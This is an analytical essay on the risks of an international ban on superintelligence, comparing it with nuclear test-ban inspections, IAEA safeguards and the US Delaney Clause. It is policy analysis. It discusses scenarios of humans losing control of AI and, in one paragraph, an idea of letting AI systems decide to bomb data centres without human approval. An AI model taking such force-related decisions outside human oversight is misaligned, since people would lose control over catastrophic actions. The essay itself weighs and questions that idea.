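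Unused algorithms can accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and the governments in charge would forbid the ones they judged too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to set off an intelligence explosion by themselves. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, every government that feared such a project would be tempted to build it first.

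How much the extra chips add to the risk depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could create a much greater danger than the one the deal removed.

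Davidson's argument is about a managed slowdown. A ban that restricted research would leave fewer forbidden methods for someone to use. But the MIRI draft would let monitored factories keep making AI chips, so the number of chips could still grow for as long as people wanted to run existing models. Under the AI Futures estimate, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take ten weeks if the world's computing power had grown tenfold by the time the ban collapsed. If computing power had halved, the explosion would take about 19 months, giving governments more time.

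Another commenter on Davidson's essay went further and argued that chips are the main danger in any case. In this view, today's language models learn new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion soon, but the money they earn pays for an enormous number of chips, which somebody with a better method could use. Other readers disagreed about language models, and METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic supports them. Whichever side is right, a ban that stopped large training runs but let data centres multiply would leave the hardware ready for anyone who found a better method.

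### Ways to make a collapse less dangerous

The AI Futures Project built its plan around an answer to this problem. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo explains that if the deal fails, everyone should return to where they were before it, so the parties should destroy every data centre built since the deal began. The project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese military, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

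Davidson doubts that this would work. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating state might have copied its best models to a safe place. That state might also have secretly disabled the mechanism that shuts down its chips, and it could fly in troops to defend the data centres. Locating the data centres becomes harder with more than two powerful states. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, so the United States would depend on China to destroy some of them.

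Davidson's greatest worry is that the wronged country would decide not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks expects an attack in return. This plan requires China to destroy American data centres even though the United States would then destroy China's. Destroying the data centres also would not help China win the race that followed. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. The older chips that each country keeps in storage, out of the other's reach, are split 80% to 8%, so after the destruction China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

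The cost would also be enormous. Chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them would have to be destroyed too, or the cheating state could quickly replace what it had lost. By then, all of this would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of what both countries own.

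Some of the suggested fixes are fairly modest. Developers could train AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the verification system, and states could keep their armed forces away from the countries that host their data centres. Davidson also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would let an AI attack a nuclear power's property to prevent humans from losing control of AI, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

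Building fewer data centres is a simpler remedy. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building more is justified only if growing quickly brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the chips can be reliably destroyed.

Davidson leans towards freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly, partly because this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but they will find it very hard to tear down thousands of data centres once they have built them. However, software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and progress through software may lead to models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall.

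A ban could avoid much of this choice by limiting both chips and software. Negotiators could add a cap on the total number of AI chips to the MIRI draft, or let the stock shrink as chips failed. If the ban then collapsed, a racing state would have to build factories and data centres before it could do much, and other governments would see the construction. With a smaller world stock, a covert project's hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total, and AI would cost all its users more, which could worsen political fatigue. A smaller stock is still probably the best available protection against a sudden restart, because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to bomb data centres in a crisis.

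### Published estimates of the total

Few researchers have tried to estimate the total risk under any international agreement, and the estimates that exist measure different things. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two MIRI researchers, comes closest to assessing a ban. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four kinds of catastrophe. In the first, states build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and then use them. In the others, the American government races for global dominance, companies continue much as they do now, or rival states hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

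| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The halt gets the best possible rating on every danger except lock-in, perhaps because a dictator could also use the powers needed to enforce a long halt.

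These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and their institute campaigns for a halt. The ratings are also in words rather than numbers, so "low" could mean 1% or 10%, which is a large difference when the outcome is extinction. Barnett and Scher acknowledge drawbacks to a halt, including that it is difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy. The table suggests that a halt looks safer than the alternatives to people who have studied all of them closely, but it doesn't show how safe a halt would be.

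In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The scenario gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The 15% is for a managed slowdown that ends with developers deliberately building superintelligence around 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved, so it can't be applied to a ban. Part of that risk must come from things a ban would forbid, and a ban would remove or postpone that part. But a ban that lasted beyond 2040 would be exposed to cheating and collapse for longer. Whether one puts the risk under a ban above or below 15% depends mostly on how durable one thinks the ban would be. Kokotajlo's number is also a personal judgement, though he has spent a year working through the details of one plan for such a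 slowdown.

*AI Survival Stories* takes a more systematic approach. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- AI becomes that powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- AI becomes that powerful and has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

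The paper treats these as four layers of protection, all of which must fail for destruction to follow. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, that probability is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance. Somebody who puts most hope in a ban might give the four layers 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chances of working, which makes the probability of destruction 48%. Somebody with more faith in alignment might get 21.6%.

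All of these inputs are illustrative. The method works well for showing that a very low estimate of the danger requires great confidence in at least some of the layers, but it doesn't measure how likely a ban is to work. The calculation for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance, also has an error. The paper puts the lower end of the resulting range at about 24%, but 0.75^4 is about 32%.

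The method is still useful for showing how much a ban could reduce the risk. For the person who puts most hope in a ban, the risk of destruction would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 68%, if the ban had no chance of working. A 30% chance that the ban works brings the risk down to 48%, and a 90% chance would cut it by nine-tenths, to 7%. For the person who gives every other layer an even chance, a 90% chance that the ban works also cuts the risk by nine-tenths, from 12.5% to 1.25%.

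That is probably a little optimistic, because the layers may not fail independently. If superintelligence arrives because a government secretly broke the ban, its builders are unlikely to have taken the most care over its goals or monitored it most closely. The chances of alignment and detection should then be lower than if developers had worked openly.

Cappelen and colleagues' totals are not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's or with the 20-year cases. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not a world in which AI merely holds political power. They also look thousands of years ahead, and note that no ban brought about by an accident has yet shaped a technology for nearly that long. When discussing the monitoring of powerful AI, they warn that small risks add up over such periods, and the same applies to the risk that somebody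 builds superintelligence despite a ban. If that risk were a constant 0.5% a year, it would add up to 99% within a thousand years. To keep the total below 10%, the annual risk would have to average about 0.01%, nearly fifty times lower.

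## How have other absolute prohibitions dealt with the risk they could not remove?

Governments have enforced other absolute prohibitions even though they could not rule out every violation. In arms control, states promised not to test, make or keep certain weapons, and had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In American food law, Congress barred additives that cause cancer, which left regulators to decide what to do about traces too small to matter.

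### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect explosions in the air or the sea from outside the other's borders, but seismometers could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow three inspections a year, but President Kennedy's government wanted seven.

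*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no seismologist had calculated either one. The changes in the numbers support this. The United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, while the Soviet Union offered three and withdrew that offer in 1961 (TIME, *World Test Ban Chronology*). In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy pointed out that the United States had since come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and said he had hoped for a matching concession. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered two or three only to get an agreement. By April, the Americans and British were suggesting a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper report of the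 time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

Better instruments justified some of this movement. Suppose that seismometers leave 100 unexplained tremors a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. If better seismometers cut the unexplained tremors to 20, the chances rise to 60% and 92%. Three inspections with the better seismometers are therefore nearly twice as likely to catch a test as seven with the old ones. In March 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* similarly argued that advances in seismology had made Washington's insistence on inspections look unwarranted, although Washington maintained that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons.

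American officials disagreed about how many inspections a test ban needed. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a panel that agreed a ban could hold back American weapons, but wanted the government to weigh this risk against the other risks it faced in trying to prevent a war. On that view, the right number of inspections depended on how dangerous it would be to have no treaty.

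The two sides never agreed on a number. They left underground tests out of the treaty they signed later that year, which removed the need for inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The two countries carried out more than a thousand underground tests over the next three decades.

Negotiators of an AI ban could make a similar bargain by covering large training runs and leaving out research and small clusters, which are harder to inspect. Leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty was tolerable because one more test made little difference between countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. An AI ban with the same kind of gap might allow the work that leads to superintelligence.

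### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised never to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert material from power stations and laboratories. Its inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the agency had to decide how much missing material would matter, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, and how likely they should be to notice it.

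Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how an advisory group spent several years answering these questions with numbers. The group submitted the numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Many were still in the agency's 2001 glossary and its 2022 edition.

| Target | Figure | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
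| Significant quantity, the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Yes, in the 2022 glossary |
| Timeliness goal, the target time for noticing a diversion | One month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for use, three months if it is in spent fuel, one year for low-enriched uranium | The monthly check still applied in 2025; the agency may allow longer where it trusts a state's declarations |
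| Detection probability used in choosing samples | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") in 2001 | Yes, with a 50% "medium" level in 2022 |

The timeliness goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

The detection probability decides how many containers an inspector checks. The 2022 glossary gives the basic formula:

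n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to get one significant quantity. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them, so D is four.

- For a 90% chance of detection: n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 44 containers.
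- For a 50% chance: n = 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/4)) ≈ 16 containers.
- For a 20% chance: n = 100 × (1 − 0.8^(1/4)) ≈ 6 containers.

The inspector would have to open nearly all the containers to be certain. The stated probabilities also assume that an inspector who measures an emptied container always recognises that it has been emptied, but according to the glossary, this may not be true.

The agency no longer applies the same detection goals to every state. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts now work out the routes by which each state could obtain a significant quantity and how long each would take. They set higher goals for routes that are quick or involve the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method for 45 states.

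Cochran, writing for a conference on Iran, thought the original targets far too lax. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had earlier concluded that a skilled state could build a bomb with much less material, and that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. Cochran also found the one-month goal puzzling, because a state that already had the metal could finish its bomb parts in seven to ten days. But a month was also too short for diplomats to stop the state after inspectors raised the alarm.

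Measurement error could also hide a diversion. A small reprocessing plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium. The measured amount typically differs from the plant's records by 0.5–1%, which is 4–8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. At a commercial plant ten times the size, the discrepancy could be enough for several bombs.

The IAEA can miss such targets by months when a state stops cooperating, as Iran has. The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check of highly enriched uranium, but Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that inspectors had had no access to Iran's stock for five months. They had last measured about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly ten significant quantities. An IAEA board document (2026) later put the gap at nearly a year. In September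 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Two months later, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack.

An AI inspectorate could copy much of this system. It could set a significant quantity of chips and a deadline for detecting that this many are missing, and it could use the same formula to choose samples at declared data centres. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If inspectors set the significant quantity at 100,000 H100e and the computation needed fell threefold a year, the equivalent quantity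 after five years would be about 400. They would have to keep revising this figure without knowing how much computing power superintelligence requires.

### Finding a violation in time to respond

American governments have usually judged arms treaties by a looser standard than certainty. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, stated the best-known version in 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Nitze considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

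This standard deliberately tolerates small violations. The Soviet Union might have hidden a few banned missiles, but it had thousands of other warheads, and a few extra missiles would not have let it win a war. The United States only needed to be confident that it would discover any violation large enough to matter while it could still respond.

Under a ban on superintelligence, any time the other parties need to respond to a covert project reduces the time inspectors have to find it. This delay matters most when the project is fast. At the 20% annual chance of detection used in an earlier example, inspectors have a 67% chance of finding a five-year project before it succeeds. If the other parties need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have to find the project within four years, and the chance falls to 59%. For a fourteen-year project, the same delay lowers the chance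 only from about 96% to 95%.

The idea of a militarily significant violation fits superintelligence less well. Ten hidden missiles are roughly ten times as bad as one, and neither number decides a war between large nuclear powers. A hidden AI project may not affect the balance of power for years and then determine it by succeeding once. The parties would have to treat any project with a real chance of success as significant, however small it looked.

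Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that a government will respond well. In 2008, according to the United States, Russia began testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. Neither country has suffered a nuclear attack as a result, and both have had years to adjust. A state that had let a rival build an uncontrollable superintelligence might not have time to adjust.

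### How long past cheats stayed hidden

The worst known case is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspections. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, which made cheating seem less dangerous. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it while secretly expanding a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

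One large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

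Nuclear inspectors have had more success, but they have also missed a great deal. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and credit inspections and national intelligence with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. But they describe how inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive programme until 1991. Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site throughout the 1980s while Iraqi scientists did forbidden work in other buildings there.

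| Programme in a state that had joined the treaty | Hidden from | Exposed | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group |
| Libyan uranium enrichment | About 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Western intelligence and a seized ship |
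| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |

These five programmes stayed hidden for a combined 54 years. Five discoveries in 54 years is an annual hazard of about 9%, which would give a project a 38% chance of staying hidden for ten years. This figure is very rough. Intelligence agencies knew about some of the programmes before the public did, which would raise the hazard. So would counting programmes that other states discovered early and quietly stopped, as the United States did in Taiwan. Programmes that have never been found are also missing from the list, and including them would lower the hazard. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them, although it had not yet joined the treaty when it built them.

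Routine inspections exposed none of the five cases. Inspectors in Iraq succeeded only because the country had lost a war and had to let them in. In the other cases, the evidence came from spies, defectors, exiles and a search of a ship. An AI ban would probably depend on similar sources to find hidden chips and the people using them, although an AI project might involve fewer people who could reveal it.

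Nuclear inspectors also had an early success in North Korea. When they first sampled its plutonium in 1992, their measurements showed within months that the country had separated more than it had declared. A 1994 deal then froze its plutonium production for eight years. But the deal broke down, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006, even though inspectors had given other governments more than a decade of warning.

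Allison and Herzog observe that detection has improved in bursts, each after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, and Libya's disclosures led to better analysis of trade data. This kind of learning was possible because none of the four nuclear programmes in the table had produced a bomb when it came to light, and even a successful one would have left the rest of the world able to respond. The parties to an AI ban could learn from a covert project that they caught in time, but if one succeeded, they might lose control before they could learn anything from it.

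Daley adds a political reason for caution. Nuclear treaties often rested on both sides accepting that neither could safely attack the other. If the leader in AI expects to gain a lasting monopoly, it has much less reason to accept limits or share information. More intrusive inspections also reveal more secrets, and AI tools that help inspectors analyse their data could help them infer others. Daley therefore draws on arms control for methods, but does not assume that AI rivals could strike the same strategic bargain.

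### The Delaney Clause and the meaning of "no residue"

American food law began with a stricter rule, the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, and it sets no minimum dose or probability. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

Congress made an exception for animal drugs in 1962. Farmers were giving cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that speeds growth and can cause cancer. The exception allowed such drugs as long as FDA-approved tests found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

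This wording caused trouble as chemistry improved. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains that Congress apparently assumed a chemist could look hard enough to be satisfied that nothing was there. But every method has a detection limit, and a more sensitive method may find something in the same piece of beef. A drug could pass one year and fail the next without any change in the animal, the drug or the danger to the person eating the meat.

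The FDA had been unable to conclude that no trace of a substance would remain, according to its 2002 notice *Animal drugs, feeds, and related products*, so it decided to define "no residue" by risk instead. In 1973 it proposed a limit of one in 100 million on the lifetime risk of cancer, and in 1977 it raised the limit to one in a million. Under the rules it adopted in 1987, a detectable residue still counted as "no residue" if the risk was below that level.

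A legal opinion from the Department of Justice sets out the calculation. The FDA first estimated the concentration of the drug in a person's whole diet that would produce the accepted risk. It then estimated how much of the diet came from each food that might contain the drug, and worked out how much of the drug each food could contain. For example, if one part per billion was acceptable in the whole diet, and treated meat made up a third of it, the meat could contain three parts per billion.

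A one-in-a-million risk still causes deaths when a whole country is exposed to it. If all 330 million people in a country ran exactly that risk, about 330 would get cancer from the residue over their lifetimes, or four or five a year. The real number would be lower, because most people would eat less than the limit and regulators try to overestimate the risk. Statisticians could not distinguish those few cases from all the other cancers.

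In 1995 the Justice Department concluded that the FDA could not treat a residue as absent when the agency's approved method had found one. The 2002 notice revised the definition of "no residue" to mean that the approved method detects nothing. The risk calculation remained as a guide to how sensitive the method has to be, so the FDA now allows for some risk in its choice of method instead of in its definition of "no residue".

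RAPS's *FDA Changes Regulation* reports that the FDA later applied its one-in-a-million limit to the risk of cancer in people instead of in the test animals. This could allow a drug that causes cancer in animals by a process that does not occur in humans.

### When courts refused to excuse trivial risks

Regulators also tried to find an exception for trivial risks in the Delaney Clause itself. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. The FDA relied on the principle, often accepted by courts, that agencies may ignore matters too small to be worth regulating.

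A federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). It accepted the FDA's estimates for the purpose of the case and agreed that the risks were trivial. But it ruled that Congress had banned cancer-causing colourings without letting the agency excuse small risks, so the approvals were unlawful.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar case over pesticides. Its rules for raw crops let it weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks, but the Delaney Clause applied when a residue became more concentrated in processed food. The EPA might therefore allow a pesticide on tomatoes but have to forbid it in tomato paste. It tried to ease this conflict by allowing four pesticides in processed food because it judged their cancer risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court ruled that only Congress could make such an exception.

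Congress changed the law four years later, without a dissenting vote. Turner (2011) explains that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 left the Delaney Clause unchanged but exempted pesticide residues from it. The Act instead limited the cancer risk from residues in both raw and processed food to one in a million. The PFFC's *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause* quotes the law's test, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and notes an extra tenfold safety margin for foods that make up much of children's diets. The new rule was looser than the old one for processed food but stricter for many raw crops.

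Courts allowed some flexibility over what the ban on cancer-causing additives covered. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), an appeals court let the FDA approve a green dye that contained traces of a cancer-causing impurity, which would have been illegal as an additive on its own. The court allowed the dye because, as a whole, it had not caused cancer in tests.

The clause still applies to other additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said this happens through a process that does not occur in people. A categorical prohibition can therefore remain in force for decades and require bans that the regulators enforcing it do not think necessary for safety.

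The American cases suggest that clear wording in an AI ban can stop officials from excusing small violations, but that people seeking exceptions will then dispute what the ban covers. A company that cannot argue that its forbidden project is safe may argue that it falls outside the definition of superintelligence or is applied research. Governments might change the definition after a few unpopular decisions, as Congress did for pesticides.

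The one-in-a-million standard is much harder to transfer. In the earlier 20-year example with a constant hazard, the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 2%, which is 20,000 times higher. The harm is also distributed differently. If a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of cancer, most likely one or none of them will get it, and regulators can lower the limit if they later find that they underestimated the danger. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction will most likely kill nobody, but if the extinction does happen, everyone dies and regulators cannot correct the limit afterwards.

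## Does a categorical ban depend on a judgement of acceptable risk after all?

Some AI companies hope to use AI systems to solve the alignment problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". A critic might reply that a ban is a gamble too, at better odds, and that somebody still has to decide which odds are good enough. Step by step, the objection runs:

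1. A ban on superintelligence leaves some probability of an AI catastrophe.
2. Governments could lower that probability with stricter limits, more inspections or earlier use of force, but each of these has a cost.
3. A government that knows this and stops short of the strictest possible ban has judged the remaining risk acceptable, given what it would cost to remove.
4. A regulator who licenses AI projects below a stated risk tolerance makes the same kind of judgement.
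5. Therefore a ban is just another risk tolerance, and its advocates cannot reject licensing on the ground that no risk of extinction is acceptable.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third and fourth are less secure. A critic could also settle for a weaker conclusion, either that nobody can run a ban without estimating probabilities or that a ban implies some risk tolerance but still differs from licensing in other ways. Governments have to make at least five decisions in designing and running a ban, and the objection applies to some better than others.

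### Which conduct to forbid

The first article of the MIRI draft forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means". Nobody knows which step of further progress would produce it, so the parties also promise to avoid activities that materially advance towards it. The draft defines dangerous AI activities as those that "substantially increase the risk" of somebody creating superintelligence. Without the word "substantially", the definition would also cover an undergraduate statistics course or a new power station, since each raises that risk a little.

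Scher and colleagues had to choose their numerical limits without knowing how large a training run could produce a dangerous AI. They set the limits low because limits that were too high could be disastrous. They did not expect AIs trained below 10^24 FLOP with the methods of 2025 to be dangerous, and noted that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless. They wrote that allowing anyone to train on 16 H100s "probably poses minimal risk".

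Besides the danger, Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would not break by accident and that inspectors had some hope of enforcing, and they allow that eight chips might turn out to be a better limit than 16. They also considered a much stricter plan, in which governments would decommission the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that later broke the ban might then need a decade or more to replace them. They decided against this plan because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they do not think the extra warning time is clearly worth the loss of safe AI services. They describe their own plan as an attempt to balance benefits and drawbacks, and admit that it may not balance them optimally.

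The objection applies closely to the draft's low ceiling on training runs. The draft allows small runs, and even a small run has some chance of going badly wrong. Allowing them therefore implies a judgement that this chance is low enough to live with, even without a number for it. The ceiling could be defended as plain caution, but that defence would still rely on this judgement.

### How much checking to require

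The draft requires operators to switch off their chips when the technical body lacks "sufficient assurance" about their use, but does not define "sufficient". It also limits short-notice inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year in each country, unless the Executive Council agrees on another number. The limit of 20 is a political choice, like the three and seven inspections that Khrushchev and Kennedy argued over.

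Suppose a country has 400 buildings that could conceal a data centre, one of them does, and inspectors choose among them at random. Twenty inspections a year would have a 5% chance of finding it within the year, and 80 would have a 20% chance. Real inspectors would do better, because they would use intelligence to choose the likelier sites, but they would still not be certain to find it.

A government that settles for 20 inspections may have asked for 80, been refused, and signed because having no treaty looked worse, without judging the remaining risk acceptable. Even someone who found every risk of extinction intolerable could make that choice, since it only requires a view about which option is less dangerous. The third premise therefore holds only when the government could have had stricter checks and declined them.

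### When suspicion justifies action

The draft allows inspection of a suspected site on the basis of "credible information". It allows an attack only as a last resort, on the basis of "credible evidence", and the attack must be necessary and proportionate. The Executive Council reviews any attack afterwards. The draft doesn't specify a probability for any of these terms, so officials would have to estimate one, at least roughly.

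Suppose that 2% of the large industrial buildings in some region hide a covert project, and that a satellite picks up a heat pattern ten times as common at the guilty sites as at the innocent ones. The chance that a building with this pattern is guilty is

(0.02 × 10) ÷ (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 17%.

That is probably enough to justify an inspection, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. But a government trying to minimise expected harm would attack only if the probability of guilt exceeded 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse it would be to leave a real project alone than to attack an innocent site. If *k* is 4, the threshold is 20% and the government should hold back. If *k* is 19, the threshold is 5% and it should attack. When the site belongs to a nuclear-armed state, a mistaken attack could start a catastrophe, so *k* may be much smaller than it first appears.

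A government that refused to consider the odds would have to either attack on any suspicion or wait for certainty, and neither is a serious policy. The claim that nobody can run a ban without estimating probabilities is clearly right here.

### When to lift the ban

Only a permanent ban avoids a judgement of acceptable risk, and a later legislature could reconsider even that ban. A long record of success in alignment research cannot prove that the next, much more capable system will be safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely, but one scientist may take "safely" to mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and another a 1% chance.

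Scher and colleagues tell leaders to compare pauses of different lengths by weighing the likelihood and consequences of their risks and benefits. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might still be too short.

In the earlier example with a constant 0.5% hazard and a 20% chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, each year of the ban adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Deliberately building a superintelligence with a 1% chance of catastrophe would add as much risk as ten more years of the ban. Leaders who cared only about avoiding an AI catastrophe in the next decade or two would therefore wait until the risk of building it was very close to zero. Leaders who lift the ban sooner want what superintelligence could provide, or protection from some other danger, and accept a chance of extinction to get it.

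The objection is most convincing for a conditional ban, because ending the ban requires the same decision that a licensing regulator makes, but made only once and for the largest project of all.

### Whether to keep the ban if cheating seems likely

Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk of a covert project elsewhere against the risk of building superintelligence themselves. Such leaders would be treating the ban as one option among others. A leader who treated it as an absolute duty would keep to the ban no matter how likely cheating seemed.

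A simple model shows what the comparison involves. Let *q* be the chance that the covert project succeeds before anyone stops it, and *D*_rival the chance that its superintelligence then causes a catastrophe. If the leader keeps the ban, the risk from the project is *q* × *D*_rival. Suppose that if the leader ends the ban, the leader's own country is certain to build superintelligence first, with a chance *D*_own of catastrophe. Ending the ban lowers the risk only if

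*q* > *D*_own ÷ *D*_rival.

| Risk from the leader's own superintelligence | Risk from the rival's | Ending the ban lowers the risk if the covert project's chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 100%, so never |

If both projects are equally dangerous, even strong evidence of cheating is no reason to leave the ban, because leaving makes a superintelligence certain rather than possible. The model makes leaving look better than it would be, since the rival might win the open race and both sides would be in a hurry. It also omits the fear of living under a rival who controls a superintelligence that works as intended, which might matter more to many leaders than anything in the table.

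The leader needs estimates of all three quantities but does not need to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because a person can choose the smaller of two risks while thinking both are intolerable.

### What MIRI concedes when it argues from a 10% chance

Scher and colleagues argue from probability. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and say that accepting it would be inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A hundredth of 10% is one in a thousand, so the comparison suggests a tolerance far below 10%. In the draft's preamble, the parties declare that its measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction", not that they will eliminate it.

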